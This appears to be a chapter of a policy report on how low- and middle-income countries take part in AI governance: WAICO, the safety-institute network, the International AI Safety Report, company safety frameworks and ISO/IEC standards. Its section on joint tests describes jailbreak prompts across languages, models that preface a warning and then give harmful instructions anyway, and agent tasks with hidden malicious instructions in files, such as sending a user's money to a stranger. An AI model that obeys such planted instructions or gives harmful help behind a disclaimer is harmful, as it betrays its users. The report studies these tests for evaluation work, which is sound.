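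The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping whose largest powers are China and Russia, welcomed the group in a 2025 statement on AI, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The statement also supported a central role for the UN. The version in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine governments: Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. India, also a member, is not listed, but it joined the other BRICS countries in a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, which also supported a central role for the UN.

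That same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). António Guterres attended. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A second group, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

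SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members of WAICO. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Under the income classification used for the New Delhi summit, all the members are LMICs except Brunei, Oman and Russia.

| | New Delhi declaration | UN scientific panel | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMIC ratio | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.37 |
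| Ratio for low-income countries | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

WAICO is the only one of the three in which LMICs have more than their proportional share, but low-income countries still have less than theirs. The list includes four of them, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Sudan and Togo, and Togo has since moved up an income group. The members have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40% of the world's population, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. SESEC also repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population, which is high.

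Any state may join. A Council will make the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. They do not include writing common rules or testing models. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Spread evenly over the other 128 LMICs, that is about 39 places each, which would make a big difference to a ministry with one AI specialist, depending on what the courses teach.

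The organisation is not yet operating. In early November, almost four months after the signing, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The organisation had 38 founding members by then but was still in preparation, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报). Signing a treaty is a more serious step than endorsing a declaration, but for most members the treaty has yet to have any practical effect.

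### Wider representation or a rival bloc

CISS and Economic Daily argue that WAICO gives a voice to countries that other forums ignored. Economic Daily adds that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented. South Africa, Pakistan and Viet Nam, none of which had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, all joined WAICO. WAICO also concentrates on capacity, which developing-country governments say they want most.

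Membership does not guarantee influence. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified the agreement first and has far more AI expertise than any other member. A Kenyan delegate might find it just as hard to change a Chinese draft in Shanghai as a British one at Bletchley. Nobody has published evidence of how the 29 original signatories shaped the agreement. Other members' influence will be easier to judge once the Council takes a decision that China did not propose.

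The less favourable reading is that China is building a bloc. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two diverging paths, one led by China through WAICO and open-source AI, the other led by the United States through export controls on chips and models. WAICO's membership partly supports this reading. All nine governments named in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's statement joined, while SESEC's list of members includes no G7 or EU country. India, Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria are also missing from the list, so WAICO does not represent the developing world as a whole.

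However, several members clearly don't see themselves as having chosen a side. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI two months after they joined WAICO. Brazil's public-services minister, Esther Dweck, attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai, but Brazil has also endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, as has Kenya.

In 2024 ASEAN agreed with the United States to collaborate on interoperable approaches to AI governance, and in the same month it only "noted" China's governance initiative. Turobov and colleagues call this multi-alignment, meaning that ASEAN works with every major power without committing to any. The group has kept this position, but seven of its 11 members have since joined WAICO: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Viet Nam. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste are not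 on the list.

Joining two organisations would create a regulatory silo only if it led to incompatible technical requirements. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to its members adopting Chinese-led standards. Members could end up adopting those standards without any rule from the Council. If officials train on Chinese testing tools and their government then buys Chinese systems, the easiest safety requirement to write is one that those tools can check. A developer from Bangalore or Toronto would then need a second set of tests. American companies can have the same effect when they train officials and sell the cloud services.

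Chinese institutions usually present the UN as the solution to fragmentation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system and widely accepted standards as early as possible. It partly blames export controls and technological blockades for the lack of cooperation. WAICO will show whether China is willing to bring its own organisation's work into such a system, or whether its support for the UN is mostly limited to backing resolutions.

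### Have regional positions reached global texts?

The African Union, now a G20 member, wants its strategy to help shape global digital governance. So far, though, it is easier to trace what regional bodies and forums have borrowed from the UN and the EU than the reverse. The Kigali declaration refers to the UN's Global Digital Compact, as Natorski points out, and the Santiago Declaration relies on UNESCO's recommendation. Okolo and Raji cite research that found some of the EU AI Act's language in the African Union's strategy. Even when raising the complaint about exclusion in an October 2024 speech, ASEAN's secretary-general used the UN advisory body's figure of 118 uninvolved countries.

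Influence has run in the opposite direction at least twice, both times in the UN General Assembly. In one case, China drafted the 2024 resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. China is an LMIC, but almost no other LMIC can match its diplomatic resources.

The other example better shows what a small country can do. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia that Tajikistan had proposed. Tajikistan, a lower-middle-income country of about 10 million people with no frontier AI company, got governments from every region to accept a text on its own region's needs. They had little reason to object, because the resolution is about Central Asia and requires nothing of AI developers or regulators elsewhere. A regional position that changed what other countries must do would be much stronger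 evidence of influence, but neither resolution does this.

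## Safety institutes, the shared scientific report and company commitments

The AI summits have led to more practical work than most of the regional texts. Governments now test AI systems together, scientists report to them on the risks of advanced AI, and companies have promised to publish safety plans. This work is the best evidence so far for the third link between a summit and national law, which is shared tests and standards. A few LMICs take part in the testing and the scientific review, but they have almost no part in the company promises.

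### From a British task force to a network of ten

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The early ones had no regulatory powers, so they could advise a company but not order it to change a model. According to Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), most people credit Britain with the idea. Britain announced a task force on the most advanced models in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, and later turned it into an institute. The United States announced one in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024.

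By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had a safety institute or a close equivalent. The summits don't explain all of them. The EU had been designing a body to govern AI since 2021, and its AI Office regulates companies as well as testing models. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre. But Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had much in common and that the process leading up to the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced all three. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that people had begun to call the spread of institutes the "Bletchley effect".

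The network that leaders proposed at Seoul launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to the Kenya News Agency. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes Kenya as a founding member and the network's only African member.

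Kenya is one of nine member countries, which gives LMICs a ratio of 0.17 on the measure used for the summits. That is lower than Bletchley's 0.53 and even the 0.20 for the small core that Velasco and colleagues proposed.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", as the New Delhi declaration did two months later. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that the American institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement, so the network is not purely scientific.

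No other LMIC has joined the network. In July 2026 it had the same ten members as at its launch, which did not include China or India. India's government announced its own safety institute in January 2025. But in October 2026 the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that the country still needed one, and warned that others would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world.

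### What the joint tests did

The network has published three joint tests. Kenya's role grew with each.

| Exercise | Systems tested | Languages | Kenya's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 14 | None |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed AI agents, plus two models for cybersecurity | 9 | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated the tasks into Kiswahili, and reviewed and analysed results |

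The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot. In one part, the American institute gave Meta's Llama a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists the need for consistent methods among the pilot's main results.

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts, including requests for help with crimes and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking). They translated the set, in full or in part, into nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on the two models using its testing platform, Moonshot. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its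 judgements.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. The share was slightly lower in most other languages than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. A common fault was to begin with a warning and then provide some of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

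A shared test is hard to design because laws differ between countries. One prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* being protected by copyright. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model could help someone copy the poem there without infringing copyright. Results become harder to compare if every country removes or rewrites such prompts, but if they all keep the prompts, some will be testing compliance with another country's law.

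The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent attempted them in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden malicious instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass these, the agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction.

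The better agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task. In English, this happened in about 30% of such tasks. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but the difference disappeared or reversed in some categories.

Britain led a separate part of the exercise on cybersecurity and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's role.

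The network had published no further joint test by October 2026. AI systems have improved greatly since July 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The methods and translated prompts have remained more useful. They also fulfil one of the plans ministers announced at Seoul, to share evaluation datasets.

### What Kenya contributed and what it controlled

Kenya's ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks in the third exercise. Besides Kenya and the two institutes leading the exercise, only France wrote new tasks. The exercise's report names Kenya as the source of the ten tasks, so Kenya's influence is easy to trace.

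But Kenya did not run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. It separates control over the design of a test from control over its infrastructure, meaning computing power, access to models and funding. In the third exercise, Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea helped design the tests without leading them. Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method.

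Adan and colleagues classify this as "extractive collaboration", their term for projects in which African participants contribute work but don't control the design or infrastructure. The label seems too harsh for the third exercise, because Adan and colleagues credit Kenya with part of the design and Kenya's staff co-authored the report. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in any of the exercises either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published documents can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run the tests or preferred to leave them to others.

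The division of work still has a drawback. In the third exercise, the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could report the errors in Kiswahili, but the lead institute controlled the judges and their instructions. Nobody represented India, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. The pattern was different in the second exercise, where the AI judge did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with human reviewers on 19% of answers, compared with at most 5% in Kiswahili.

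Lack of equipment only partly explains who runs the tests. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of pregnancies for a study that needed only one ordinary graphics card, yet all the analysis took place in Spain. In another, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI designed and ran its own study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. An American foundation paid for the study's computing, about 20 hours on high-end processors. Sunbird had the money and the expertise, and it decided what to publish.

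Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, with direct access to the models. Kenya could then repeat a test when a developer updates its model, without waiting for the network to organise another one.

### Whether members accept one another's results

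Developers cannot yet use a test result from one country in the network to satisfy a regulator in another. Most of the network's institutes do not approve AI systems, so they make few decisions that the others could recognise. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers over developers, and the test of recognition would be whether it accepted a report from Singapore or Nairobi in place of its own.

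So far, the members have worked on making their results comparable. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the answers. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what they are testing for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

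The members and companies in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. This matters because two regulators could accept the same test and still ask for different reports, one with the raw answers and the other with only a score and its margin of error.

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, meant for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, which settings to record and how to find out what a model can really do. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreement on these matters should make evaluations more comparable, but not that any government will accept another's findings. The guidance therefore makes it easier for governments to do so later, but it does not yet remove a developer's need for a second test.

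The network's effect is also limited because China, which has many of the world's leading AI developers, is not a member. Even full recognition among the ten members would leave a silo between them and China.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the promise at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks. After the summit, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, to lead the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

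The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage them. The IISD, a sustainable development research organisation, highlights the 2026 edition's advice to use several layers of protection. For example, a developer might study how someone could misuse a model, test it for dangerous abilities before release, and collect incident reports afterwards.

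Governments take part through an advisory panel. Each participating country nominates one person, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN. In the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser and Brazil's was a professor at the University of São Paulo. So a nominee might be close to the government or quite independent of it.

The panel comments on drafts but does not control them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the more than 100 experts who contributed to it had "full discretion" over its content. If Kenya's nominee thought a draft neglected mobile phone fraud, Bengio and the writers would decide whether to change it. A secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute supports them.

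Twenty-nine countries nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. Eleven of them are LMICs, made up of the ten that attended Bletchley plus Mexico. That gives a ratio of 0.57, about the same as at Bletchley, because the panel originated from that summit's guest list. Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. Endorsing the New Delhi declaration did not give a government a seat on the panel.

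Of the 30 countries on the earlier panel, only the United States is missing. Chatham House noted that the United States did not back the report. China still takes part. The report therefore lacks support from the country with the most frontier developers, although many countries with few such developers support it.

Nominating an expert does not commit a government to the report's findings. The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio (2026) states that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. This makes it easier for China, India and Britain to sit on the same panel, but also makes the report's effect on law hard to trace.

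There are signs that officials in LMICs use the shared scientific report. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* reports that researchers and a Kenyan government representative met at Daystar University in September 2026 and heard a presentation of its main findings. The presentation doesn't show that the report changed Kenyan policy, but the report gives ministries a review that few could afford to commission themselves.

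### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and companies from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI, from China, was the only signatory based in an LMIC. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

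Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A framework explains how the company will test its models for severe risks and at what point a risk becomes intolerable. If the company cannot keep a model's risks below that threshold, it should not develop or release the model. For example, a company might set its threshold at giving a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add effective protections or hold the model back.

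The deadline, nine months away at the next summit, gave companies a reason to act, which Velasco and colleagues count as one of the strengths of regular summits. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. None of the 12 was Chinese, so no signatory based in an LMIC had published one.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 would still have scored only 52%. These scores cover only what the companies wrote. Outsiders have much less evidence about whether they follow their frameworks, because the Seoul text gives no government the right to inspect the companies.

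### From company frameworks to law

Safety frameworks have since entered law in two places with many frontier developers or customers.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | Publish a safety framework |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | A voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the AI Office |
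| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State law, with fines | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |

The dates alone don't show that Seoul produced both later texts, but the case is fairly good for the EU code. In their memo, Velasco and colleagues write that the code built on commitments from the summits. Several of them were in a position to know. Bengio, for example, chaired a working group that drafted the code. But they were arguing for the summits' importance, and they wrote before the Paris summit, when the code was still a draft. Comparing the drafts with the Seoul text would show which requirements came from Seoul.

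The Seoul commitments did not shape the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, because EU governments had already agreed on the Act before the summit. The commitments could only have influenced how developers meet those duties. Signing them also did not bind a company to the code. Meta signed the commitments in 2024 but refused to sign the code in 2025.

The evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced SB 53 is weaker. The law requires much the same document as the commitments, but that similarity does not establish influence, and California's own legislative history explains it more directly. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to write a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on their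 report. California would probably have considered such a law without any summit.

Some companies also had frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI followed that December. The Seoul summit most likely spread an existing practice to companies that had not adopted it. This could still have helped the legislators, because it is easier to require a document that most large developers already produce.

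Developers can use much of the same framework for both the EU code and the Californian law, which reduces duplication and makes them one of the clearest examples of interoperable rules for frontier AI. LMICs played little part in creating them. Their ministers attended the Seoul summit, but the companies made the commitments, and European officials and Californian legislators wrote the later rules.

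### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US developers signed a separate agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is voluntary.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

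One government can move faster than a summit, and the US government has more influence over the six companies than any other government because all six are American. Outside auditors would also fill a gap left by the Seoul summit, if they are free to report what they find. But the accord covers no Chinese, French or Korean developer, and other governments had no formal part in it. It will save developers work if the EU later accepts the same audits, but if the American standards require different evidence from the EU code, the companies will have to satisfy both, and the accord will have added to regulatory silos.

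### What a country without an institute gains

Of the 129 LMICs, 128 are outside the testing network, but they still benefit from some of its work. When a developer fixes a dangerous fault that an institute has found, users in Lagos get the safer model at the same time as users in London. LMICs benefit less when the problem is fraud in local languages or bad medical advice, which a foreign institute may never test for.

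The published materials can help institutions run their own tests. A university in Tanzania, for example, could download the second exercise's Kiswahili prompts from Moonshot's public website and try them on a chatbot that the health ministry wants to buy, without having to design or translate a test. At two minutes per answer, one reviewer could check 699 answers in about 23 hours. France's institute has also written advice for evaluators with little time or money, which suggests starting with quick tests and going further only where those tests find a problem.

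The test reports are less useful to a buyer. Vij and colleagues found a difference of up to 31 percentage points between the two models in Kiswahili but do not reveal which was which, so an official in Dar es Salaam can learn that the choice of model matters a great deal but not which one to choose.

Countries outside the network also have no say in which risks it tests next, and they cannot join when its members discuss results they consider too sensitive to publish. Setting up an institute would not guarantee an invitation, and it can be expensive. Britain committed about £100 million to its institute up to 2030. The American one started with about a dozen staff and $10 million for a year, which is still a large sum for a small country. A country could start more cheaply with a few people who can run the network's public tests in their own languages and publish the results, as Sunbird did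 with speech recognition.

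## Technical standards and common reporting forms

A regulator that has no reason to trust a test designed abroad may still accept one that follows a standard its own country has adopted. Technical standards could therefore let a developer use the same evidence in several countries, which the testing network has not yet made possible. Most work on standards began before the summits, and an LMIC can join much of it without a summit host's invitation, although finding experts to send is much harder.

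### How one standard can serve several laws

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how staff assess a system's effects on people and what records they keep. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

Suppose the company with the loan-scoring program gets a certificate. Country A, which wants a risk file, might accept the records the company keeps under the standard. Country C, which wants an audit by a locally licensed firm, might license the auditor that issued the certificate. The two laws would still differ, but the company could meet both with the same work. Country B would still have to test the program on its own data, because a certificate for good management does not show that the program treats women fairly.

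A standard has legal force only if a government gives it that force. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* explains that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory when national legislation refers to it. A law can also keep a standard voluntary but presume that a company following it complies with the law, as the EU's AI Act does with certain European standards. ISO's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* reports experts' advice to base rules on international standards. The advice is sensible, though ISO has a financial interest in it because it sells standards.

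Trade rules encourage governments to adopt common standards. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. The World Bank lists national security, health, the environment and geography as legitimate reasons to deviate. A government that follows the standard can defend its rule much more easily in a trade dispute.

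The agreement covers only goods, however, which limits its importance for AI. It would apply to AI inside a medical scanner, but a loan-scoring program that banks use online is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has much weaker rules on standards. Where the stronger rules apply, they pressure LMICs to adopt standards that these countries may have had no part in writing. The WTO's principles for standards bodies therefore include finding "tangible ways" to help developing countries take part, according to ILNAS's *Standards Analysis ICT Sector Luxembourg* (2026).

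### From proposal to ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of 170 national standards bodies, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). It works closely with a similar network for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2017 the two created a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, and the American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 43 standards and had 49 projects under way, according to ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute.

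Countries join SC 42 as participating or observing members. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings. Observers receive the documents and may comment on them and attend meetings, but they have no vote on the subcommittee's own decisions, such as which projects to start. Under ISO/IEC rules, most of these decisions require a simple majority of the participating members that vote.

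In April 2026 Singapore put forward a standard for testing generative AI, described in IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It would cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A proposal like this normally goes through five steps:

1. A national body submits an outline. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must offer experts.
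2. The experts write a draft in a working group. They take part as individuals and do not represent their governments.
3. National bodies comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until they have dealt with the main objections.
4. All full members of ISO and the IEC may vote, even those outside SC 42. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
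5. If the experts then make technical changes, members vote again under the same thresholds before publication.

These thresholds let a minority block a standard. If all 58 participating members voted and nobody else did, 15 votes against would defeat a draft. LMICs could probably find 15 votes if they agreed with one another. But blocking a draft does not produce an alternative. A country that wants a test to cover Kiswahili needs an expert in the working group at the second step.

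The process also takes years. The meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, show that SC 42 set up a group to study a management standard in October 2019 and approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001 a year later. Publication took another three years. A ministry has to keep an expert on the subject throughout, despite elections, budget cuts and better job offers.

### Which countries take part

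SC 42 grew from 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO, to 58 participating and 25 observing members by July 2026, according to ILNAS. ILNAS does not name the countries, but an older list, probably from 2023 or 2024, names 41 participating members. Thirteen of them are LMICs: Azerbaijan, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

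That gives LMICs a ratio of 0.47 on the measure used for the summits, slightly below Bletchley's 0.53. Low-income countries, with three on the list, have a ratio of 0.54, well above their 0.33 in New Delhi. If none of the 41 has left, the ratio for LMICs is now between 0.34, if all 17 newcomers are rich, and 0.77, if all 17 are LMICs, so they are under-represented even in the second case.

Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. The table below compares the older membership list with more influential positions and with attendance at a meeting of the parent committee. *第130回 ISO理事会 報告* (Noda, 2026) lists the members of ISO's governing council.

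| Group | Total | LMICs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 participating members, older list | 41 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Leaders of SC 42's working groups, November 2024 | 13 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Participating countries at the parent committee's meeting, May 2026 | 25 | 5 | 0.30 |
| ISO Council, April 2026 | 20 | 7 | 0.52 |

The two leaders from LMICs were a Chinese expert, who led the group on computational approaches, and a South African, who co-led a joint group on language processing. SC 42's chair is American. LMICs are better represented on the ISO Council, which oversees ISO as a whole but does not write AI standards.

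SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo in May 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa among the participating members, and Peru as an observer. No other Latin American country is listed, so meeting in Brazil did little to attract other countries in the region. SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April was its first in South-East Asia. The organisers expected experts from more than 35 national bodies, well short of the 83 members and observers.

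International organisations can also take part as liaisons, which can see documents and contribute but cannot vote. ISO's list of liaisons for SC 42 includes the European Commission, the European Parliament, the OECD and UNESCO, but not the African Union or ASEAN, although both have written their own AI texts. If these two bodies became liaisons, small African and Asian countries could follow the work through them fairly cheaply.

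Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people but 32 delegates who follow international and European AI standards, including staff from banks, law firms and Amazon. India has about 2,000 times as many people. In 2024, though, when the Bureau of Indian Standards reviewed the five experts it had listed for SC 42's group on data, only one replied and was ready to resume contributing. India seems to depend on very few people for this kind of work, although it can clearly lead it. It runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on software engineering, and the expert who replied had edited a published SC 42 standard.

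China has far more people to draw on. Over 400 people attended three days of meetings of its national AI standards committee in December 2025, according to SESEC's *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026). That is more than the roughly 250 experts expected at SC 42's international meeting in Singapore.

### What it costs and who helps

In 2025 the World Bank and ISO surveyed 116 national standards bodies about all their work. On average, bodies in low-income countries took part in 7% of ISO's technical committees, compared with 84% for bodies in high-income countries. They sent about nine delegates to committee meetings in 2024, while bodies in high-income countries sent about 525. Only 13 of ISO's 24 low-income members replied, and those that didn't were probably no better staffed, so the real gap may be wider.

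Full members of ISO pay a fee and may vote and help govern the organisation. Countries can choose a lesser membership that gives them no part in its governance. Besides the fee, the country or the expert's employer usually pays for the expert's travel and working time. Online meetings reduce the travel but not the working time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, makes its decisions by email to save on travel, yet 80% of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. The World Bank reports that regular IETF participants spend about nine hours a week on the work, or more than a fifth of a full-time job.

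Reading the standards costs money too. At an illustrative 150 Swiss francs each, SC 42's 43 standards would cost 6,450 francs, a negligible amount for Amazon but not for a university department in Kampala. In 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its standard on AI terminology free. That is a good place to start, because countries that define terms the same way can compare their rules more easily, but companies cannot be certified against a terminology standard.

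The ISO action plan for developing countries for 2026 to 2030 is one of several support schemes. It offers sponsorships, coaching and twinning, in which a less experienced standards body works alongside a more experienced one. Developing countries make up three-quarters of ISO's members, so the funding must be spread across many countries. The plan's priorities are trade, food security and climate change, and AI appears mostly as background. A standards body in Malawi might reasonably assign its one sponsored expert to food safety instead of AI.

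Training on AI standards often teaches people to apply a standard that others have written. In Viet Nam in September 2025, the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body, helped train 19 people from 14 economies to use ISO/IEC 42001 (APO, 2025). Singapore and ANSI also planned training for ASEAN countries alongside SC 42's meeting, and ISO ran a workshop there for officials and standards bodies from 15 countries.

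More ambitiously, Okolo and Raji suggest that countries set up working groups on how AI standards should work in places with poor internet access or different approaches to privacy. These groups could write proposals that a rich country would be unlikely to write, such as a test for medical chatbots that have to run offline on cheap phones. The countries would still need experts to carry the proposals through the ballots.

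### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. It is much quicker to make than a standard because nobody has to agree on new wording.

In October 2023 the US standards agency NIST and Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published a crosswalk between their voluntary frameworks. The American framework sets out what an organisation should consider when managing AI risks. Singapore's, called AI Verify, combines questions about a company's procedures with software that runs tests.

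A crosswalk can save work on fairness testing, for example. One step in the American framework is to evaluate a system for bias and document the results, and AI Verify includes a statistical test of fairness. The company with the loan-scoring program can run the test once, compare how often the program wrongly rejects women and men, and use the same report for both frameworks. Without a crosswalk, its staff would have to read both texts to discover the overlap.

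The saving has limits. The American framework sets no maximum error rate, so a company could document a badly biased program and still comply with the clause. Two clauses on the same subject may also require different evidence, as the Infosys speaker in Geneva said about transparency. A crosswalk makes it easier for two governments to recognise each other's evidence later if they want to, but it does not oblige a regulator to accept any.

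Of these tools, a crosswalk may still give a small LMIC the most benefit for its effort. Two officials in Nairobi could match Kenya's requirements to ISO/IEC 42001 in a few weeks without anyone's permission. Foreign developers would then know which of their existing documents Kenya could use and what else it needs, such as a test in Kiswahili. However, Kenya would be fitting its rules to a standard that others wrote, though it could at least state what the standard leaves out.

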